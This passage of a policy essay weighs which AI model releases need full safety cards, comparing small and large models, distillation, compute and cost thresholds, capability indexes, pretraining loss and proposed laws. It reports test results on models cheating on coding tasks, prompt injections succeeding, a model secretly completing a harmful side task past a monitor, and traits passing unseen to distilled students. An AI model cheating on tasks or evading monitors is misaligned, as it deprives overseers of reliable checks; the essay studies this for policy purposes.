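which is slightly better than Sonnet's 46.1%. This is surely too pessimistic. An average of 3.3% more likely means that Haiku solves a few easy challenges fairly often and the rest never, in which case repeated attempts add little. Long attacks may also need prompts above 100,000 tokens, where Haiku costs five times as much. But a developer that relies on the larger model's results should ideally compare the two models at equal cost as well as on single attempts.

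### Refusals, attacks and honesty

The argument is much weaker for how a model behaves. Developers post-train each model separately, so size doesn't indicate whether a small model will refuse more or less than a large one. The table uses cards and summaries that report both sizes. Higher scores are better in the first three rows, and lower scores are better in the others.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Did better |
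|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful coding requests | Haiku 5.5: 84.3% | Opus 5.5: 81.0% | Smaller |
| Refusing harmful tasks on a computer | Haiku 5.5: 82.6% | Opus 5.5: 79.5% | Smaller |
| Safe answers to biology experts' attacks | GPT-5 thinking-mini: 93.6% | GPT-5 thinking: 92.1% | Smaller |
| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts | Haiku 5.5: 7.1% | Opus 5.5: 1.0% | Larger |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | Haiku 4.5: 6% | Sonnet 4.5: 1% | Larger |
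| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Haiku 4.5: 30% | Sonnet 4.5: 53% | Smaller |
| False answers to short factual questions | GPT-5 thinking-mini: 26% | GPT-5 thinking: 40% | Smaller |
| The same, for the previous generation | o4-mini: 75% | o3: 46% | Larger |

The small model does better in five rows out of eight, which is reassuring about small models but not about the argument. Someone who had only the Opus 5.5 results would have expected prompt injections to succeed against Haiku 5.5 about 1% of the time, and the true figure was seven times as high. Most of the weakness was in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, on which attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends the model for browser use, which is close to the kind of work where it was weakest. (The test left out the extra protections in Anthropic's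 products. In another test, with an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5.)

GPT-5 thinking answered 55% of the factual questions correctly, with an error rate of 40%, while thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, with an error rate of 26%. If these are all shares of the full set of questions, as they appear to be, the large model declined to answer 5% of the time and the mini version 52%. When they did answer, the large model was wrong 42% of the time (0.40 ÷ 0.95) and the mini version 54% (0.26 ÷ 0.48). So the mini version is better at declining when it doesn't know the answer, but the answers it does give are less reliable. The smaller nano version was wrong in about 74% of its answers.

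o4-mini, which came out only four months before GPT-5, almost never declined, and it gave false answers to three-quarters of the questions. Two small models from the same company therefore differed from their larger siblings in opposite directions. No assessment of the larger models could have predicted that.

Less capable models may also misbehave on their own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's frontier but poses more alignment risk than earlier Sonnets, though still very little. Anthropic tested whether Haiku 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. On one such test, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Lower ability probably explains part of the gap, but Haiku also often declined to try, which a developer can discover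 only by testing Haiku.

### Small models and last year's flagships

A model is "smaller" relative to others of its generation, and small models improve quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini on 14 April 2025 and, in the launch post, compared it with the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then its flagship non-reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.1 mini, April 2025 | GPT-4o, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
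| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 13.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| Aider (edits to existing files) | 31.6% | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 23.6% | 33.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored clearly higher than GPT-4o on mathematics and science and cost 83% less, though it was worse at fixing software. The science gap is partly due to how OpenAI marked the answers. GPT-4o would have scored about 54% with the method OpenAI used for GPT-4.1, which is still well below GPT-4.1 mini's score. GPT-4.1 mini also scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on the mathematics test, but by less than one question.

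A developer therefore has to check that this year's small model is no more capable than last year's flagship, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna's biology scores, before treating the flagship as an upper limit.

The same thing has happened with dangerous capabilities. Haiku 5.5 came out on 7 October 2026, 99 days after the larger Sonnet 5, and according to Pogorelec it outperformed Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. Anthropic put Haiku 4.5 well below the level at which a model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It treated the next generation, Haiku 5.5, as having reached that level and gave it the same biology safeguards as Opus 5.

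A cheaper model can quickly come to need safeguards designed for a flagship. Sonnet 5.5 matched the cybersecurity abilities of Opus 5, which was two months older, so Anthropic launched it with protections like those on its most capable models. It had not done this for a Sonnet before.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation supports the argument from the larger model to the extent that the student learns the teacher's good behavior, which depends on the examples it is trained on. If the teacher's examples are all solutions to mathematics problems, the student may learn the mathematics without learning what to refuse.

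A student may also learn things that nobody can find in the examples. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers, which never mentioned cats, and the student sometimes took on the obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that such a student would name the cat as its favourite animal and write things like "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in a small open Qwen model. Other researchers later reproduced it in a small Google Gemma model.

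If a harmful trait can be passed on this way, a developer can't rely on removing harmful text from the teacher's output to prevent this. Both generations of Haiku were trained on some data from other models, which for Haiku 4.5 included reasoning written by earlier models.

Cloud and colleagues found, however, that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A small model with its own pre-training run has a different base from the flagship it is distilled from, so the usual kind of distillation may carry little of this risk. A pruned model is more exposed because it starts from the teacher's weights, which makes it a new snapshot of the same model.

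The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If this is right, the effect is less of a concern for developers that train all of a student's weights. This is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments are best taken as a reason to test the student directly, which would reveal an inherited fault regardless of how the student acquired it.

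### Whether a teacher's compute counts

A distilled model can have much of a frontier model's ability after a small fraction of the training. Whether a law based on compute covers it depends on which operations the law counts. Suppose a teacher has 500 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer then trains a student with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, half of them written by the teacher. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the teacher's share of the text takes

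2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 operations

| What the law counts | Total | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also writing the data | 1.24 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also training the teacher | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

California's SB 53 does not mention distillation. The training compute it counts includes the original training run and the developer's later modifications to "a preceding foundation model". A pruned model is fairly clearly a modification of the large one, so it would keep the large model's total and remain a frontier model however small it became. A distilled model with its own training run is not a modification of its teacher in any ordinary sense, so the developer could release it without a transparency report even if it was as capable as the pruned model.

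The EU's rules count more computation. A recital to the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before its release, such as "synthetic data generation", and the Commission's guidelines do the same. That puts the student in the example over the European threshold. The recital mentions generating the data but not training the model that generates it, so the last row of the table goes further than the EU's rules. A developer whose student is over the threshold may still be able to do less testing by treating it as "similarly safe or safer" than the teacher.

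Counting the compute used to train the teacher model would close the gap in California's law but would cover far too much. Every model that learned from a frontier model would count as a frontier model itself, even a tiny program that sorts customer emails. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 avoided this by adding a spending threshold. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as frontier if its developer spent more than $5 million on the computing.

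The floor would exclude the email sorter, but it again raises the question of which costs to count. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training the student in the example would cost about $3.3 million, which is under the floor, while training it and generating its training data would cost about $17 million.

Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, which has no distillation clause. The June text therefore shows one way a law could treat distilled models, but it is not a reliable guide to what New York will require.

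## Significance: the proposed criteria compared

Some proposals would decide which releases need a full safety document by the model's training cost or test scores, and others by its number of users or the size of its developer. Several of the people who suggested these measures wanted to slow AI development, not to decide who owes a system card, but a threshold for pausing development can also be used to require a report.

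By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state wants definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or deploying a model, and that other people can verify. These tests are sensible, but an arbitrary rule could pass all of them, so it also matters whether a criterion would have covered the releases that turned out to need safety documentation.

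Under the statute, the definition of "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That phrase describes a model's position relative to other models, but the present definition uses a fixed amount of compute. The department therefore has a reason to consider measures of capability.

### Compute and cost

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the criterion. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, but outsiders can't check the figure. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below California's threshold.

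A cost threshold, like the $100 million in one version of New York's bill, is also easy to apply early, and auditors already examine company accounts. But if the price of computing falls by 30% a year, $100 million buys almost three times as many operations after three years (1 ÷ 0.7^3 ≈ 2.9). The threshold therefore rises in terms of compute, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Developers also have some freedom to decide which salaries, failed runs and data purchases count towards a model's cost.

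### A jump on a capability index

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic has its own version, which adds internal benchmarks. Anthropic introduced this version in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams.

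The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. In a simple form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 155 should score 82%. A program adjusts all the values until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Results on some of the benchmarks are enough to place a model on the scale.

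A rule could then require a full card when a model scores, say, five points above the best model its developer has already documented in full. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. Under this rule, Claude 3.6 Sonnet would have needed only a short document, while 3.7 Sonnet would have needed a full card.

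A benchmark score is easier to verify than compute, since anyone can run public benchmarks on a public model. But a developer can't be sure of the score until it has a finished model to test, which is later than it would know the compute, though it can still know before deployment.

The scores are also uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an error range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is 6.9 points wide, slightly more than the 6.5-point gap between OpenAI's o1 (142.5) and o3 (149) on Anthropic's version. Under a five-point rule, the choice of benchmarks could determine whether a model needs a full card, and the developer might make that choice.

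Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Judging whether a model was a big leap or a small step requires a scale on which every point means the same amount of improvement, as every degree does on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. If so, a five-point gain at 130 may be a much larger or smaller change than a five-point gain at 150.

The objection is stronger against rules based on the size of a score increase than against rules based on rank. A regulator checking whether a new model surpasses a named older one only needs the index to rank the two correctly. Anthropic's promise to write sabotage risk reports for models "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5 relied on this kind of comparison, and an index score would have made it easier to debate whether a model clearly exceeded it.

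One advantage of a rule about jumps is that it requires more reports when progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Since then, a jump that used to take the industry a year would have taken a little over six months.

An index of general ability can still miss a specific danger. If a model improves greatly at hacking but hardly at all elsewhere, its average over dozens of benchmarks rises only a little.

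### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). A developer can measure this loss before post-training begins.

To measure a model's loss, a developer gives the model text it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer records the probability *p* of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. GPT-4o's loss is about 0.90, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41% if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

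Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Pachocki also asks for shared transparency standards for such models by the time anyone first uses them, so his proposal could easily be extended to include a trigger for documentation.

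His uncertainty about what will emerge is the best argument for a general measure like this. Developers can only test for dangers that someone has thought of, but a sharp fall in loss may warn them of an ability nobody has written a test for. The warning also comes early, because researchers can forecast loss before a training run and measure it during one.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious for documentation is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal reports figures in which GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's index.

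| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger based on loss would have required a report on GPT-4.5 but not on o3, even though o3 is more capable by 12 points. Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a developer can't use a high loss to show that a model is weak.

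Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Apart from GPT-4.5, a loss trigger would probably not have fired while OpenAI's models came close to the company's High threshold for biology and then reached it.

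A criterion based on falls in pretraining loss would have required full cards much more often since February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, excluding an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If every fall of 0.02 required a full card, OpenAI would have had to publish one about every 11 months at the old rate and about every seven weeks at the new rate. The new rate is based on less than a year of releases, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test text is a small sample.

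Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,560, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim raises this problem about OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that OpenAI staff said it was easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for it. But the companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, and OpenAI's comes from its own private code.

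In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suspects that a developer could easily make its loss worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a known text. A hard limit would give companies a strong incentive to try. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's related worry that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A reporting rule creates much less incentive to do either, because a company that crosses the line has to write a document rather than stop.

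### Results on dangerous-capability tests

The most obvious criterion is to require full publication when a model is found to be dangerous or nearly so, and the companies' own frameworks come closest to it. The EU Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, makes this criterion usable by requiring developers to define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. A full card could then be due whenever a model enters a new tier, however small the change from the previous model.

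Companies define both the dangers and the levels differently. METR's comparison shows that Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation, which is not one of OpenAI's tracked categories, and that Meta's framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The baselines differ too. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon more than the tools available in 2021 would. A model that only matched a rival's could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's, which uses a "uniquely enable" standard. A law that relied on each company's tiers would therefore treat identical models differently.

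This criterion is also not simple to apply. A developer has to run and interpret the evaluations, and experts disagree about borderline results. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a public model, but they usually lack the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the questions that the developer keeps secret to protect the test.

### Users, access and behaviour

Jurinčić's complaint that so many businesses would adopt GPT-4.1 is in effect an argument for counting users. The EU's AI Act already does this in a small way. When deciding whether to treat a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, the Commission may consider how many registered users the model has, and the Act presumes a large effect on the market once 10,000 European businesses have access.

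The number of users matters most for mild, common harms. An update that harms one user in 100,000 each week would harm 5,000 people weekly in a product with 500 million users and perhaps nobody in a product with 50,000. For a biological attack, the number hardly matters, because one user is enough. A developer updating its default model knows in advance roughly how many people will get the update, but it can only guess how many will use a new product. Companies announce total users but seldom break them down by model, so outsiders could check the figure only approximately.

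New kinds of access are easier to observe. Anyone can see when a developer opens a model to free users, gives it control of a web browser or lets people download its weights. OpenAI's framework lists such changes as a reason for new tests, and PauseAI's letter to Google would have made a report due when the public gained access. This criterion would also cover a model that moves from 50 vetted companies to everyone, a case that California's law misses.

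A criterion based on behaviour would require a document when a fixed set of tests shows a marked change from the previous version. The EU Code supports this approach by treating changes in a model's tendencies, as well as its abilities, as potentially material. Outsiders could make the same comparison only while the old version remains available, and OpenAI often replaces it within days. The greater weakness is that a developer can't measure a change it has no test for, as happened with sycophancy.

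### Rules for the company instead of the model

A legislature can avoid much of this by attaching the duty to the developer. Revenue does better on California's three tests than any property of a model, because a company knows its revenue before it trains anything, the rule is simple, and accountants check the figure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a similar recent step by the White House, whose SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

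It is less obvious what such a company should publish. Dean and Larsen suggest that it report, perhaps every two weeks, how it divides its computing between research, customers and other uses. They would first include this report in the company's SB 53 framework and later move it somewhere with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Kaplan also wants a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, a capability index, and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

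Regular reports like these can reveal dangers that exist before any release and show the public where it has to rely on trust. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. But a hospital can't learn from these reports whether this month's model invents more drug doses than last month's. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a small company may build a capable model, for instance by distilling a larger one.

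### A short card for every release

A developer could publish a card of a page or two for every release and a full card only for some. Its staff would then decide only how much to publish, and anyone could see whether the short card existed. The short card could list tests that were skipped, as Anthropic's much longer card for Claude Haiku 4.5 does, and mark results as new or carried over, as Google does.

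SB 53 also has two levels of report, but the level depends on the company rather than the release. A large developer must include the same contents in its report for a minor model above the threshold as for its flagship, and does not have to report on a model below it.

Even with a short card, someone still needs a criterion for deciding when the full card is due. The short card makes a wrong decision less harmful, because readers have some results and can ask for more. "Release" would also need a broad definition. If it covered only new model names, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have had neither card.

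The table sets the criteria against California's three tests.

| Criterion | Can a developer tell early? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Fairly | No |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Less than it looks | Only with access to the accounts |
| Jump on a capability index | Before release, after testing | Yes, once the benchmarks and baseline are fixed | Yes, for a public model |
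| Pretraining loss | By forecast, before training | Within one company | No |
| Dangerous-capability results | Before release, after testing | No | Partly |
| Users or new access | Usually | Yes | Access yes, user numbers roughly |
| Change in behaviour | Before release, after testing | No | While the old version is available |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Short card for every release | Yes | Yes, if "release" is clear | Yes |

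### The three federal bills

Congress may settle part of this for California, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of the state act. Three federal bills were under discussion on 4 December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would oversee evaluations of advanced AI and could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

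The FRONTIER Act combines a test for the company with a test for the model. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, he said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties, which include model cards, audits and incident reports, vary with the developer's size. The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. ArcaMax reports that the broader proposal set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in gross revenue for the previous calendar year. California uses the same figure. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and Hashim and colleagues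 call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under a licensing law, the definition of "advanced" determines whether a company needs permission to sell a product, not just whether it must publish something. Companies would have a much stronger motive to argue that an experimental version, or an update to an approved model, is not a release.

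The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, depends less on such distinctions because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine a model before it had a name. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing that limit would require measuring growth, which would make the argument between Pachocki and Kaplan a regulatory one.

### The criteria applied to five releases

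The next table applies the criteria to five cases. It assumes that a full card is due when a model scores five points above its developer's previous best on an index, has a lower pretraining loss than any of its developer's earlier models, reaches a new danger or alarm level, or is released to 100 million people. The small distilled model is the 20-billion-parameter student from the discussion of distillation. Many entries are judgements because the companies have not published the figures that would settle them.

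| Criterion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Small distilled model | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Probably not | Unknown | Probably not | No | Apparently |
| Jump on an index | Probably not | Probably | No | No | Probably not |
| Lowest loss so far | Probably not | Unknown | No | No | Probably not |
| New danger or alarm level | Probably not | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes |
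| 100 million users | Not at launch | Yes, within days | Yes | Depends on the product | Probably not |
| Marked change in behaviour | Probably | Unknown | Yes, with the right test | Often | Unknown |
| Regular report by a large company | Yes, perhaps later | Yes, perhaps later | Yes, perhaps later | Yes, perhaps later | Yes, perhaps later |
| Short card, or full at a new danger level | Short | Full | Short | Short | Full |

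The index and the loss work surprisingly badly for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its gains were small, but only the test results show that they mattered, because its predecessor had been just under OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks.

The choice of baseline changes several entries. GPT-4.1 probably scored more than five points above GPT-4o, the model it was meant to replace, but not more than five points above o1. The baseline also matters for GPT-5.3-Codex when the measure is loss. Mowshowitz dates the recent improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3, so the model would probably have triggered a rule that compared it with GPT-5.2. But he also puts GPT-4.5 about level with the later GPT-5.5, which suggests that GPT-5.3 did not beat OpenAI's previous record. If a law specified the measure but let the developer choose the baseline, the developer would largely decide whether a release required full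 documentation.

None of the criteria based on ability or resources covers the April update to GPT-4o. A criterion based on the number of users would have covered it, but would also have covered each of OpenAI's harmless updates to the same product. A rule could require a document only when an update both reaches a very large number of people and measurably changes how the model treats them. OpenAI would still have needed a sycophancy test to detect that change.

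### Missed cases and needless reports

A criterion fails when it misses a release that needed full safety documentation or requires documentation that nobody needed. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but adds needless documentation, so choosing the threshold means deciding how much needless documentation to accept to avoid one miss.

As an invented example, suppose developers make 100 releases a year, of which five matter. A strict rule requires full cards for six releases, including three of the five, so it produces three needless cards and two misses. A loose rule requires 40 full cards and covers all five, so 35 cards are needless. The loose rule avoids two misses but adds 32 needless cards, which is worthwhile if one miss is worse than writing 16 needless cards. If a short card takes a twentieth as much work as a full one and would have revealed the same problems, the extra work falls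 to less than one full card per miss avoided.

When a criterion fails to require documentation for a release that needed it, the harm depends on whether the developer skipped testing or only publication. A developer that never tested the model may release something dangerous without knowing. If it tested the model but did not publish the results, the harm falls on people who would have acted on them, such as the businesses that moved their old prompts to GPT-4.1. The harm is often small, and OpenAI's failure to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 led to no known disaster. But the harm from one missed case in cybersecurity or biology could outweigh the effort wasted on hundreds of unnecessary reports.

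Needless reports also waste testers' time and readers' patience. A rule that mostly produces paperwork loses support, and the people who draft the next rule will remember that.

Testing and publishing probably need different thresholds because they take different amounts of work. The threshold for slow laboratory studies should be fairly high. Publishing existing results takes little work beyond removing details that would help attackers, so the threshold for publishing can be very low.

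### Who decides, and publishing the reasons

Developers know the most about their models but also have the strongest interest in calling them insignificant. A regulator has less interest in doing so but knows less about the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

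Private assessors are another possibility. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, competition could also reward leniency. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new private industry.

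Involving an outside body every time seems unnecessary for the narrower question of whether one release needs a full card. The developer could decide, and publish its reasons whenever it concludes that a release is not significant. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. A company that considers such a product not high-risk must document its assessment before putting it on the market.

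The notice could be half a page. In it, the developer would name the older model it used for comparison, list the tests it repeated and the results it carried over, describe any change in access or safeguards, and identify who made the decision. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI would have had to state whether it was comparing the model with o1, with the unreleased o3 or with the rest of the industry. Readers could then have disputed a specific claim. The notice would also have brought the jailbreak results into the discussion a month earlier, if OpenAI had them by then.

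Published reasons would help most with decisions that now go unrecorded, such as a decision that an update is not a substantial modification. A regulator could also check a sample of the notices, much as Dean and Larsen propose having companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects to discourage misclassification. Developers would have to take some care over every decision because they wouldn't know which ones the regulator would examine.

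The obvious risk is that a company could publish the same boilerplate each time, saying that the model is no more capable than its predecessor. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, that would have been roughly true. A useful notice would therefore also have to list the kinds of behaviour that the developer had not tested. OpenAI's list would have had to include sycophancy, which users noticed in the update a few days later.
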